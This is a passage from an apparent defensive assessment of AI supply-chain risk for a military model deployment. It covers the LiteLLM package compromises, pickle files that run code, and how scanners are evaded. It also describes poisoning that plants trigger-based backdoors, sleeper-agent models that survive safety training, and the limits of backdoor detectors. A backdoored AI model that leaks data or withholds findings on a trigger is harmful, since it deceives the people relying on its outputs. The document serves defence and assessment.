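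Both releases went live on March 24, starting at 10:39 UTC, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. In that time, the false versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations did not specify a version and so took the newest one.

The advisory that scanners could match against was published later still, at 16:15 UTC, about three hours after the quarantine, according to a copy posted by Openwall (2026). A scanner relying on that advisory would have passed an image built and scanned at noon. A scan the next day would have flagged the image, but by then the attackers could already have had the keys.

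After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI scheme that replaces long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones and lets users check whether a release came through the project's normal process. In October, an attacker took over that process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that somebody had placed in a public code repository on May 27. Staff noticed the error and overwrote the file, but never cancelled the key. On October 10, the attacker used it to obtain a token with an owner's powers over all of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker then switched off protections on the release pipeline, pointed it at a malicious repository, and used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it.

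The official pipeline then built and signed version 1.107.0. It reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on October 21, and staff froze it there by 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* repeats a company statement that the official image escaped infection in March because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies. This time the images were infected too, and Cornelißen reports that the label "latest" pointed to one of them. A command that requested its image by hash would have kept the old one because a hash, unlike a label, always refers to the same image.

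The two attacks would have fared differently against the checks available to a military team.

| Check | March: stolen publishing credentials | October: hijacked official pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Matching against known flaws | Misses the release until an advisory appears | The same |
| Lock file, which fixes each package's version and hash | Keeps the older, clean version | The same |
| Three-day wait before installing new releases | Blocks it, since PyPI acted within hours | The same |
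| Signature or proof of the usual release process | Could have exposed the false release if LiteLLM had already offered such proof | Passes, because the official pipeline signed the release |
| Comparing the package with the public source code | Reveals the added code | The same |
| Trial installation in a sealed environment | Would probably reveal attempts to read keys and contact an unknown server | The same |

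The lock file and the wait take the least effort of these measures, but both have limits. A team that updated its lock file during the attack would have recorded the malicious version's hash as the correct one. Waiting also delays legitimate fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with vulnerability scanning, and notes that two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security fixes by default. The command could also skip the wait for urgent security fixes if it first compares each one with the public source and tests it in an isolated environment.

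During triage, a team can sometimes leave an ordinary flaw in place because its code never calls the flawed function, but it has to remove a malicious package wherever it finds one. In November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python package for building AI agents, in roughly half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) explains that the application did not have to use the package, because the attackers had included a start-up file that launched the theft whenever Python ran. The LiteLLM attackers used the same method.

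### The September 2026 instruction

The department's instruction on software requires several of these checks. All software on the department's networks must come with machine-readable evidence of its components, build and security. Build pipelines must include dependency scanning, static analysis, and dynamic analysis, which tests a program while it runs. Once software is in use, the service or agency must keep monitoring it for vulnerabilities and supply chain risks. Vendors must report critical or actively exploited flaws by a deadline that the chief information officer sets.

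The DoW classes code written with AI as "unverified input" and requires the same or similar review and security testing as for code written by hand. It does not require a special scanner. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Developers remain accountable for the result. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to mean that they could be held responsible if things go wrong.

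Suppose a coding assistant writes a function that unpacks compressed reports for the summarizer, and adds a new library to do it. Static analysis covers the function and a dependency scan covers the library. But assistants sometimes suggest packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register a package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. The scan would find no known flaw in such a package, so a person has to check where it came from.

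The instruction requires that, before using any significant open-source component, a team examine who controls the project, how its maintainers review changes, what their track record is and whether releases are signed. A review of LiteLLM should now find two compromises in seven months. The command might still keep the gateway, but it would have good reason to install updates more cautiously.

The instruction sets no severity threshold or scanning schedule, and it leaves the format of the evidence to the chief information officer. The tailoring guide's rule on high and critical findings therefore remains the more specific standard. The instruction also requires services and agencies to protect their build pipelines as critical infrastructure. After the Trivy attack, that protection should cover the scanner too. The command can pin the scanner's version, check its hash, and run it where it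 cannot read the credentials used to publish software.

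## Scanning model files for hidden code

A dependency scan does not open the model file, which the command downloads separately. In formats that can carry code, the file holds both the weights and instructions for rebuilding the model, and the server carries out those instructions when it loads the file. Anyone who can alter the file can therefore run code on the server with the access of the server's account. For the summarizer, that access could include the retrieval store and every report that users paste in.

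### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle, a storage format built into Python, can save almost any object a program has in memory. PyTorch, one of the most popular libraries for building AI models, uses it by default. An ordinary PyTorch file is a ZIP archive that contains the weights and a small pickle file describing how to put them together.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a simple interpreter. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, count 68 kinds of instruction. Most of them create a piece of data, such as a number or a list, or add one piece to another. Six can make Python run code from outside the file. To rebuild one table of weights, the interpreter works roughly like this:

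1. It reads the name of a function and imports that function from a library.
2. It reads the values that the function needs, such as the table's dimensions and the location of its numbers.
3. It calls the function with those values and keeps the result.
4. It goes on to the next instruction, until it reaches a stop marker.

The format doesn't limit step 1 to functions that rebuild models. An attacker can name a function that starts another program, and step 3 will run that function. The remaining instructions can then load a working model, so the user may notice nothing. The attack works even if no one queries the model.

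The interpreter also starts executing a file's instructions before it has checked the rest of the file. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models it had found on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Instructions at the start of each file opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets an attacker run commands on it. Loading then failed with an error, but the attacker's code had already run. Hugging Face's scanners had not marked either model as unsafe.

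To see why, the company's researchers made a harmless pickle file that wrote a line of text to disk, then inserted one invalid instruction just before the end. PickleScan, an open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, stopped with an error and gave no warning about the function that wrote the text. Python also stopped with an error, but only after writing the text to disk. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of the company's report on January 20 and changed PickleScan to handle broken files. The models were probably a trial of the technique. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them because of their unusual compression, so a victim would have had to unpack them first.

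### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to remove this danger. A safetensors file begins with a header giving the name, dimensions and position of each table of weights. The rest of the file is numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader only has to copy the numbers into memory. GGUF, another common format for language models, also stores weights without code.

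The drawback of safetensors is that the model's architecture, the code that determines how the numbers are combined, has to come from somewhere else. Pickle can store both together, which is one reason people still use it. Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files and about 900,000 safetensors files to Hugging Face over two recent quarters.

A command that accepts only safetensors still has to examine the program that reads the file. The security firm Trail of Bits (2023) reviewed the safetensors library and listed ten findings. The library did not check the positions given in the header against the actual amount of data. Loose rules for the header also meant that two programs could interpret the same file differently. These findings concern an early version, but an assessor can look for the same kinds of flaw in any new loader.

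The files that come with the weights are a larger concern. They usually include a configuration file and sometimes Python scripts. Hugging Face's transformers library, which many programs use to load models, has a setting meant to stop it from running code supplied with a model. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that let a single entry in the configuration file bypass this setting. The flaw affected installations that also had an add-on package called kernels, and it remained in the library from August 2025 until version 5.3.0 in March 2026. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that three libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple could similarly run code named in a model's metadata.

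During those months, an attacker could have taken over a command's server through a few characters in a text file, even if the command had chosen safetensors and the weights had passed every scan. The team therefore has to check every file in the folder. Safetensors also does not prevent harmful behaviour that the weights have learned.

### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

PickleScan reads a file's instructions without running them and compares the functions they name with a list of dangerous ones. ModelScan, another open-source scanner, works similarly and covers more formats. Both take seconds per file.

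A list of forbidden functions can never be complete, because Python and its libraries contain thousands of functions and many of them can start a program indirectly. A function's name also doesn't show what it is being used for. For example, both attackers and ordinary training software use getattr, a built-in function that fetches a named part of an object. Ohayon and colleagues report that about 98 percent of warnings on Hugging Face are mistaken, largely because of such functions.

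The alternative is a list of permitted functions, with everything else blocked. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* requires that a permitted function be unable to run code, read or change parts of an object, reach other Python functions, or start loading another stored object. The firm built its list from 3,000 files in the most popular Hugging Face repositories. In its own test, the scanner caught every malicious file and passed 99 percent of the clean ones. But the test was easy because the firm made the malicious files by inserting attacks into clean files from the same test, so they lacked the odd packaging that real attackers use.

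In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), Ali and Case ran several tools on 84 malicious and 252 clean files. The files come from *PickleBall* (2025), a project that analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, and blocks the rest at loading. The table also includes Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, which runs each model and monitors its behaviour.

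| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Clean files rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Forbidden functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 75 | 16 |
| Fickling | Analysis of pickle instructions, with a permitted list | 2 | 252 |
| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Observation of a trial run | 47 | 0 |

Fickling's result is far worse than its makers' figures. Ali and Case attribute this to the tool's failure to open PyTorch's archive formats and to crashes on instructions it did not support. Because the problem lay mostly in unpacking the files, the result is weak evidence against permitted lists in general. PickleBall is better evidence of the drawback of such a list, since it stopped every attack but also rejected a fifth of the clean models. Ohayon and colleagues add that its list is only as trustworthy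 as the library behind it. If an attacker has planted a function in the library, the analysis may put that function on the permitted list.

JFrog, which sells model scanning, prefers a forbidden list that researchers keep up to date. It argues that strict lists slow teams down and tempt them to switch the check off. A forbidden list makes sense for a company whose staff try out dozens of models a week, but the logistics command installs a new model only every few months and has time to investigate each rejection.

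### When the scanner and the loader disagree

Even with a perfect list of dangerous functions, a scanner can miss an attack if it doesn't read the file as the loader does. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (December 2, 2025) describes three flaws in PickleScan, two of which arose because it read files differently from PyTorch. PickleScan used a file's name to decide how to read it, whereas PyTorch looked at the contents. PickleScan also stopped scanning archives with certain errors that PyTorch ignored. In both cases the scan failed and the model still loaded. The third flaw was in the list matching, which gave some dangerous functions too mild a label.

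All three PickleScan vulnerabilities received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains*. JFrog reported them in June 2025, and PickleScan's maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 that September. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1945* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government institute's vulnerability database, records a similar, earlier flaw that let attackers hide malicious files from PickleScan in archives that PyTorch could open.

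Running several scanners helps, but they can miss the same attacks. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports tests of the four scanners built into Hugging Face, using attacks mostly in formats other than pickle. PickleScan missed all of them and classified a malicious pickle as "not a pickle". ClamAV, a general antivirus program, reported no issue with any file. Protect AI's scanner caught some attacks but passed two in the Skops format, which developers use as a safer replacement for pickle. Hugging Face shows users the most severe of the four verdicts, so they see a warning if any scanner detects the attack, but none if all four miss it.

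In March 2026, somebody exploited such a gap by uploading a model in an old PyTorch archive format that some scanners cannot read. The model opened a reverse shell. Ali and Case found it three days later, after 108 downloads, and none of the platform's scanners had flagged it. A person might have caught it, because the file was 10 kilobytes and the model was supposed to need about 300 megabytes of weights.

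JFrog advises organizations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. This policy closes many of the gaps described above, since the scanner often did report an error. It does not help when a scanner reads the wrong part of a file and reports success.

### Classifiers and trial runs

Ohayon and colleagues tried to detect malicious files without lists of functions. Their classifier, SafePickle, calculates the percentage of each kind of instruction in a file and learns from labelled examples which mixtures are typical of malicious files. It doesn't consider which functions the file refers to. The researchers collected 727 files from Hugging Face, 648 clean and 79 malicious, and labelled them by hand with the help of a tool that translates pickle instructions into readable Python.

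The best version detected 87.5 percent of the malicious test files and raised false alarms on 3.1 percent of the clean ones. These percentages fit a test set of only 16 malicious and 130 clean files, with 14 attacks caught and 4 false alarms. One more miss would have lowered the detection rate by about six points.

The paper reports an F1 score of 90 percent for SafePickle, compared with 63 percent for the best existing scanner in the same test. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But SafePickle's score appears to be an average of separate scores for malicious and clean files, while the scores for at least some of the other scanners count malicious files only. On that basis, SafePickle would score about 82 percent, which is still a clear lead.

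SafePickle lost its lead on unfamiliar files. When the researchers trained it on their own collection and tested it on PickleBall's, it still detected 93 percent of attacks but raised false alarms on 39 percent of clean files. On the PickleBall collection, PickleScan detected 97 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 7 percent of clean files. SafePickle had apparently learned what clean files looked like in the researchers' collection, and many of PickleBall's clean files looked different.

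SafePickle did better on disguised files. The researchers rebuilt nine attacks that others had designed to defeat scanners, mostly by compressing or nesting the malicious file. SafePickle caught all nine, but none had been designed to evade it. An attacker who knew that SafePickle measured the mixture of instructions in a file could try to imitate the mixture in a clean one, and the researchers leave that test to future work.

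ModelShield instead loads the model on an isolated machine, gives it a made-up input, and records the requests that the model's process makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. It then looks for sequences that match known attacks, such as reading a login key and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. Disguising the file helps an attacker much less against this method, because the disguise has to be removed before the code can run. The tool detected all 29 published evasion techniques in Ali and Case's test, and half of its scans finished within about 12 seconds.

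A trial run can reveal only what a file does during the trial. In the PickleBall collection, this method missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. Many of these did only harmless things, such as printing a message, and one had been wrongly labelled. But four were attacks on Windows, which the Linux test machine could not trigger, and five needed software that the machine lacked. Malicious code can also be written to run only on a particular date or in response to a particular input. Ali and Case recommend using trial runs together with scanners, since a scanner can find code that never runs during the trial.

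The trial machine for the summarizer should have the same libraries as the live server. The test should include querying the model as well as loading it, because 19 of 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face in spring 2026 acted only when someone used them.

### Restricted loaders and conversion

PyTorch's restricted loader, known as weights-only, carries out a pickle file's instructions but blocks functions outside a short permitted list. It checks the file using the same reading that it uses to load it, which removes the mismatches that defeated PickleScan. Its main drawback is compatibility. Ohayon and colleagues cite a finding from the PickleBall project that it rejects about 15 percent of the files on Hugging Face. One setting turns the restriction off, and someone under pressure to get a rejected model working may use it.

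A flaw in the loader is more serious than a flaw in a scanner, because the loader handles the file on the machine that needs protection. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, a specially made file could corrupt memory in PyTorch's restricted loader and possibly run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw.

The restriction also protects only the programs that use it. In July 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) reported that a widely used library for image models could run code from a malicious checkpoint, a saved copy of a model. An assessor should therefore check which function each program in the application calls to load its files.

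Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes its executable instructions, but the converter first has to load the pickle. Trail of Bits found in its 2023 review that the tool for converting PyTorch files could run an attacker's code. The command should therefore convert the file on a temporary machine with no network connection or stored passwords, copy out only the safetensors file, and then erase the machine.

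Malicious code could still change the numbers during conversion. If the developer has published a safetensors version, the command should use that and skip the conversion. Otherwise, it can load the pickle with the restricted loader on another temporary machine and compare those numbers with the ones in the converted file. The converted file's hash will differ from the original's, so the team needs to record both hashes and explain how it converted the file. Without that record, the assessor cannot trace the running file back to its download.

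### What an alarm means

Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 model files is malicious, and that a scanner detects 95 percent of malicious files and raises false alarms on 1 percent of clean ones. If a department scans 10,000 files, it can expect:

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms;
- 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99 false alarms.

The chance that any one alarm is true is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99), or about 1 in 106. The scanner is fairly accurate, but clean files are so much more common than files with hidden code that even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than true ones.

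Ali and Case obtained a similar result with real files. They ran four scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face, and at least one scanner flagged 565 of them. They examined these by hand and found that 8, or about 1 in 71, were malicious. Malicious files were more common than in the example, but so were false alarms, partly because they counted a warning from any of the four scanners.

ModelShield scanned 105,000 Hugging Face models and found 41 malicious ones, about 1 in 2,600. Ali and Case class only two of those as real-world malware, which would be about 1 in 52,000. Both figures exclude any malicious models the tool missed, so the true share is unknown.

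False alarms are a serious burden for a site that scans every upload, but less so for the logistics command, which needs to examine only one model. An analyst there can spend an afternoon finding out which function caused an alarm. But staff who have seen many harmless alarms may dismiss the next one without looking.

A pass is harder to interpret. In the example, 9,899 clean files and an average of 0.05 malicious ones pass the scan, so a file that passes has about a 1 in 198,000 chance of being malicious. The scan appears to cut the risk by a factor of twenty, but that figure depends entirely on the 95 percent detection rate, which researchers measure on malicious files that someone has already collected.

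An attacker can download PickleScan for free, change a malicious file until it passes the scan, and publish only that version. The scanner may still detect 95 percent of the malicious files in a researcher's collection, but it will detect almost none of this attacker's files. If every attacker did the same, a file that passed would have about a 1 in 9,900 chance of being malicious. That is slightly higher than before the scan, because the scan would have removed only clean files.

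Some attackers don't test their files against scanners first. PickleScan caught 94 percent of the malicious files in the PickleBall collection but only 56 percent of the 41 that ModelShield found, so a published detection rate can be far from the rate on recent uploads. The gap doesn't prove that attackers had tested their files against PickleScan, since the newer files also used formats that it cannot read. But someone trying to enter a military network would have more reason than most to test, so the command should assume that the rate is even lower for the attacks it cares about most.

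The false-alarm rate can also vary with the files tested. In tests by Ohayon and colleagues, PickleScan flagged every clean file in one collection and 7 percent of those in another. An assessor can therefore learn little from a vendor's accuracy figure without knowing which files the vendor tested.

### A rule for admitting model files

Because a determined attacker can get past a scanner, a command is safer if its server cannot run code from a model file at all. DoD's tailoring guide lists control SC-18(4), "Prevent Automatic Execution", for AI models during both development and use. SC-18 covers mobile code, which is code that arrives from elsewhere and runs on the local machine, such as a script in a web page. A pickle file that runs a function when a server loads it fits that description well. The guide also lists SC-18(1), on identifying unacceptable code and taking corrective action,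 and SI-3, on protection against malicious code.

Organizations choose which of the guide's controls to apply, so a command could leave out SC-18(4). The guide also marks the control only for the model, although the inference server, which belongs to the host, has to enforce it. If separate teams assess the model and the host, each could assume the other has dealt with the control. The security plan should name the team responsible for it.

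A sound rule for the summarizer would have these parts:

1. The live server loads only formats that hold numbers, such as safetensors, and refuses everything else. An intake check confirms the format from the file's contents as well as its name.
2. The team examines every file in the model's folder, removes scripts that the application does not need, and turns off any setting that lets a library run code supplied with a model.
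3. The team scans the whole folder with at least two tools that work differently, and loads the model in a trial run on an isolated machine. An error, a timeout or an unreadable file counts as a rejection until someone has explained it.
4. The loaders and scanners have known, current versions. As of the flaws described above, that means at least PyTorch 2.10.0, transformers 5.3.0 and PickleScan 0.0.31.
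5. The team records the hash of each file it admits, and the server loads nothing without a matching hash.

The format requirement gives the most protection. It would have stopped the 2025 reverse shells and the files that exploited PickleScan's flaws, whether or not a scanner recognized them. The remaining parts address risks the format doesn't remove, mainly malicious configuration files and flaws in the loader.

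An assessor can test the requirement directly by replacing the model, on a copy of the system, with a harmless pickle file that creates an empty file when loaded. The server should reject the pickle, and the empty file should not appear. If the empty file appears, the server has run code from a model file, and SC-18(4) is not satisfied, however many scans the real model has passed. The assessor should repeat the test after every update to the inference server, because a new version may support more formats or change a default setting.

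Some models will be available only as pickle files. The command could convert one in isolation, as described above, and admit the converted file. If the model also needs custom code that safetensors cannot hold, the team should take that code out of the pickle and review it like any other source code. If neither is possible, the authorizing official has to decide whether the model is worth the risk of running an unknown developer's program on the network. A summarizer is probably not worth that risk, because many comparable models are available in safetensors.

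## Provenance, tampering and backdoors in model weights

A model file can pass every check for hidden code even if someone has trained the model to misbehave. The logistics command has to answer three questions about the weights themselves, each with its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the supplier released? | A hash and a signature | Whether the supplier's own file is sound |
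| Where did the model come from? | Records of who trained, adapted, converted and uploaded it | Whether the records are true, and what each party did to the model |
| Does the model behave as claimed? | Tests of its answers and analysis of its weights | Inputs nobody tried, and backdoors the tools cannot recognize |

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a phrase, is present.

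### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common method of calculating a hash, produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The military command calculates the hash of the file it downloaded and compares it with the hash the developer published.

If the developer lists the hash of a weights file on the download page, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature protects against this. The developer uses a secret private key to sign the hash of each release and publishes the matching public key. The command then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the hash of its own copy. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a signature that passes. The command still has to confirm that the public key belongs to the developer, for example through a certificate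 from an organization it trusts.

Large models come in many files, so the developer should sign a list of all their hashes, including those of the configuration files. Otherwise an attacker could alter the configuration without invalidating the signature. Many people quantize open-weight models, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Quantizing changes the weight files, so the developer's signature no longer matches them. A military command that downloads a quantized copy from a third party must therefore trust that party as well as the developer. It is safer to verify the original, quantize it in-house and sign the result.

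A valid signature proves only that someone with the key approved this exact file. The attacker who hijacked LiteLLM's release pipeline in October 2026 got a valid signature on malicious code. A developer whose training data had been poisoned would sign the resulting model like any other.

For models, the DoD tailoring guide lists controls on provenance (SR-4), validation that a component is genuine and unaltered (SR-4(3)) and code authentication (SI-7(15)). It does not specify what a signature on a model should cover, so the command has to decide that in its security plan.

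### Tracing a model's history

Suppose a company built the base model for the command's model, a university fine-tuned it (trained it further), someone else quantized it, and a website hosts the result. Any of the four could have altered it. Signatures at each handover would show that nobody changed the files in between, but they would not reveal what the university put into its training data.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) list poisoned web data, tampering on rented AI platforms and insiders among the ways a trojan can get into a model (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). They consider it impractical for any single organization to vet all the outside data and models it relies on. Provenance records are still useful because an assessor can use them to see whom the command is trusting and which models to recheck if one of those parties is found to be compromised.

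### "The file contains no code, so the model is safe to connect"

Someone on the command's staff might make this argument after the file has passed its scans. Set out in full, it runs:

1. The file holds only numbers.
2. The server runs no code from the file when it loads the model.
3. A model can do harm only by running code from its file.
4. Therefore the model is safe to connect.

An assessor can confirm the first premise by checking the format, and the second by trying to load a harmless pickle file on a copy of the system. A backdoor makes the third premise false, because it can do harm even when the only code that runs is the command's own. The weights determine the model's output, and people and programs act on that output. A backdoored summarizer could leave out brake faults whenever a report contains a certain contractor's name. If the summarizer can also open and save files, its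 output could cause the application to copy documents to where an outsider can read them.

The first two premises support the narrower conclusion that loading the file will not give an attacker control of the server, provided the loader itself has no flaws. This conclusion covers the security of the host but not the model's behaviour.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

During training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct piece more likely. An attacker can exploit this by adding documents to the training data in which a rare phrase is always followed by the behaviour they want. Because the phrase hardly appears anywhere else, training on the rest of the data does little to weaken the association. The model behaves normally on text without the phrase.

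Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word pieces, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text. They ran each configuration three times, producing 72 models in all.

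The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, one attacker could publish enough web pages and hope that a developer collects them for training.

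The figure of 250 may not hold for other attacks or models. Gibberish is easy to notice and of limited use to an enemy, and subtler behaviour may take more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and none had gone through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened its effect. Other work suggests that later training does not reliably remove such behaviour. Reese and colleagues describe a study of "sleeper agents", models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against known bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely.

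Poisoning also works during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Poisoning during fine-tuning is the more direct threat to a command that trains a model on its own maintenance reports, because anyone who can add reports to the collection can add poisoned ones. An attacker with access to the weights can change them directly.

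### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

Backdoored models do well on normal tests. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports on models with backdoors that leak data through their tools. These models lost less than 1 percent on a general benchmark, while the triggers worked more than 94 percent of the time. Ordinary queries accidentally set off triggers of two or three words 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the time. At a rate of 0.2 percent, an assessor who tried 100 ordinary reports would have about an 18 percent chance of setting off the backdoor at least once, and would then have to notice that something was wrong.

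*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks triggered by fragments scattered through a conversation, or by fine-tuning itself, rather than by a phrase. A model with a fine-tuning trigger could pass every test on arrival and become harmful once the command had fine-tuned it for maintenance reports. The command should therefore run its backdoor tests on the final version as well as on the download.

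### The TrojAI tests

From 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to find out whether software could detect backdoors in finished models. Testers, mainly at NIST, trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. Many were small and did tasks such as classifying images, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. Research teams practised on labelled example models and then submitted detectors, which NIST ran offline on models the teams had not seen.

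The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The teams settled on two approaches.

Weight analysis trains a classifier on statistics calculated from the weights to tell clean models from backdoored ones, without running the models. It is fast, and on models that detect malware it reached an AUC of 0.99 in two rounds. In another malware round its AUC was only 0.72, and some of its wrong predictions were so confident that its cross-entropy score was worse than if it had given every model a 50 percent probability of being backdoored. Its accuracy also tends to fall as models grow, since an attacker can spread a backdoor over more weights.

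Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to recover the trigger or the output the attacker planted. A team led by Purdue University built BAIT, a detector for language models. If a model has learned to give one fixed sentence, each word piece of that sentence makes the next almost certain. BAIT tries every word piece in the vocabulary as a possible start and looks for a continuation that the model produces with unusually high probability after many different prompts. It scored a perfect 1.00 in the April 2024 round and averaged 0.98 on a wider set of 125 models, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

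That perfect score comes from just 12 test models, whose backdoors were easy to find. One used the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model would complete the phrase after seeing only "mercury". Testers later tried the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95 percent of the time, and the worst result was little better than guessing. Weaker backdoors made much less difference in an earlier round with question-answering models, where the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. The language-model result should still worry an assessor, because an attacker who can put the trigger into hundreds of reports may need only an unreliable backdoor.

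Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved problem, and that nobody can yet be sure of completely removing a backdoor that a detector has found.

### Detectors since TrojAI

Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, tries to get a model to output poisoned training examples it has memorized. It looks for strings that recur in the output and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The result is strong, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 20 percent.

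The scanner depends on the trigger appearing in the recited text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests that assumption on a backdoor triggered by a theme, an obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 samples related to the theme, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only the sampling step and a single backdoor, but it suggests that a trigger based on meaning is much harder to find than a fixed phrase.

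Another method examines how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), it flagged every backdoor tested. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because their makers had trained them at a different learning rate, the setting that controls how much each example changes the weights. A correction removed both false alarms. The method needs clean models for comparison, and for one model family the alarm threshold was based on a single clean model.

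If the vendor keeps the weights, an assessor can only query the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests two ways of finding backdoor triggers through queries, using six backdoored models. Feeding each answer back in as the next query found a trigger in 23 of 1,067 attempts, about 2 percent. Repeating the same prompt found one in fewer than 1 percent of attempts. An assessor can make thousands of attempts with few resources, but the rate varied widely between models, so failing to find a trigger after many attempts is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

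### How far the tests resemble an assessor's work

The TrojAI tests were realistic in one important respect, since the detectors received a finished model and did not know the trigger. They were easier than the command's task in most other respects. The teams could practise on labelled models from the same testers, often with the same architecture, whereas the command has one model and nothing to compare it with. Some teams adapted their detectors to work with few or no labelled models, but Reese and colleagues say this needs more research. They also found that detectors were sensitive to training settings, which an assessor of a downloaded model may not know.

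About half the models used to test backdoor detectors had backdoors. The share among real downloads is presumably far smaller, so most alarms would be false, as with file scanners. Clean models can trigger false alarms when they learn accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors. A capable attacker would also check a backdoored model against the published detectors before releasing it. Many current open-weight models are much larger than any in these tests.

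The command can still run two detectors that work differently, and compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. An alarm would be a good reason to choose another model. A clean result should go into the body of evidence as "these tools found no backdoor", with the tools' versions and settings. An authorizing official should not trust an unknown supplier because of a clean result alone.

### Closed models and models from rival states

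A closed model is one whose vendor does not release the weights. The assessor can query it, read the vendor's test reports and negotiate contract terms, but cannot hash or scan the weights on the vendor's servers. BAIT was tested on 125 models, including three closed OpenAI models, which shows that some scanning is possible from outside. BAIT relies on the probabilities the model gives to each word piece, so the command would need the vendor to supply them.

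An open-weight model from a rival state is much easier to inspect because the assessor has every weight and can run any number of tests offline. But if the developer planted a backdoor, the hash and signature will still match, and tests are too unreliable to settle whether a backdoor exists. Running the model on an isolated network stops it from sending data abroad, but a report given to the model can still contain the backdoor's trigger. Since neither verifying the file nor testing the model can rule out a backdoor from a supplier with a motive to plant one, it is reasonable for Congress to exclude certain Chinese models by origin. The assessor then has to check the base model in the bill of materials, in case an American company has fine-tuned and renamed one of those models.

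### Vendors that can change a model after approval

When a model runs on the vendor's servers, the version testers examined in March may not be the one answering queries in June. The vendor might replace the weights, add a filter or change the hidden instructions that come before each query, without changing the product name. The command could send the same set of test questions every day and look for changes in the answers. This would catch many updates, but not one that affects only inputs outside the set.

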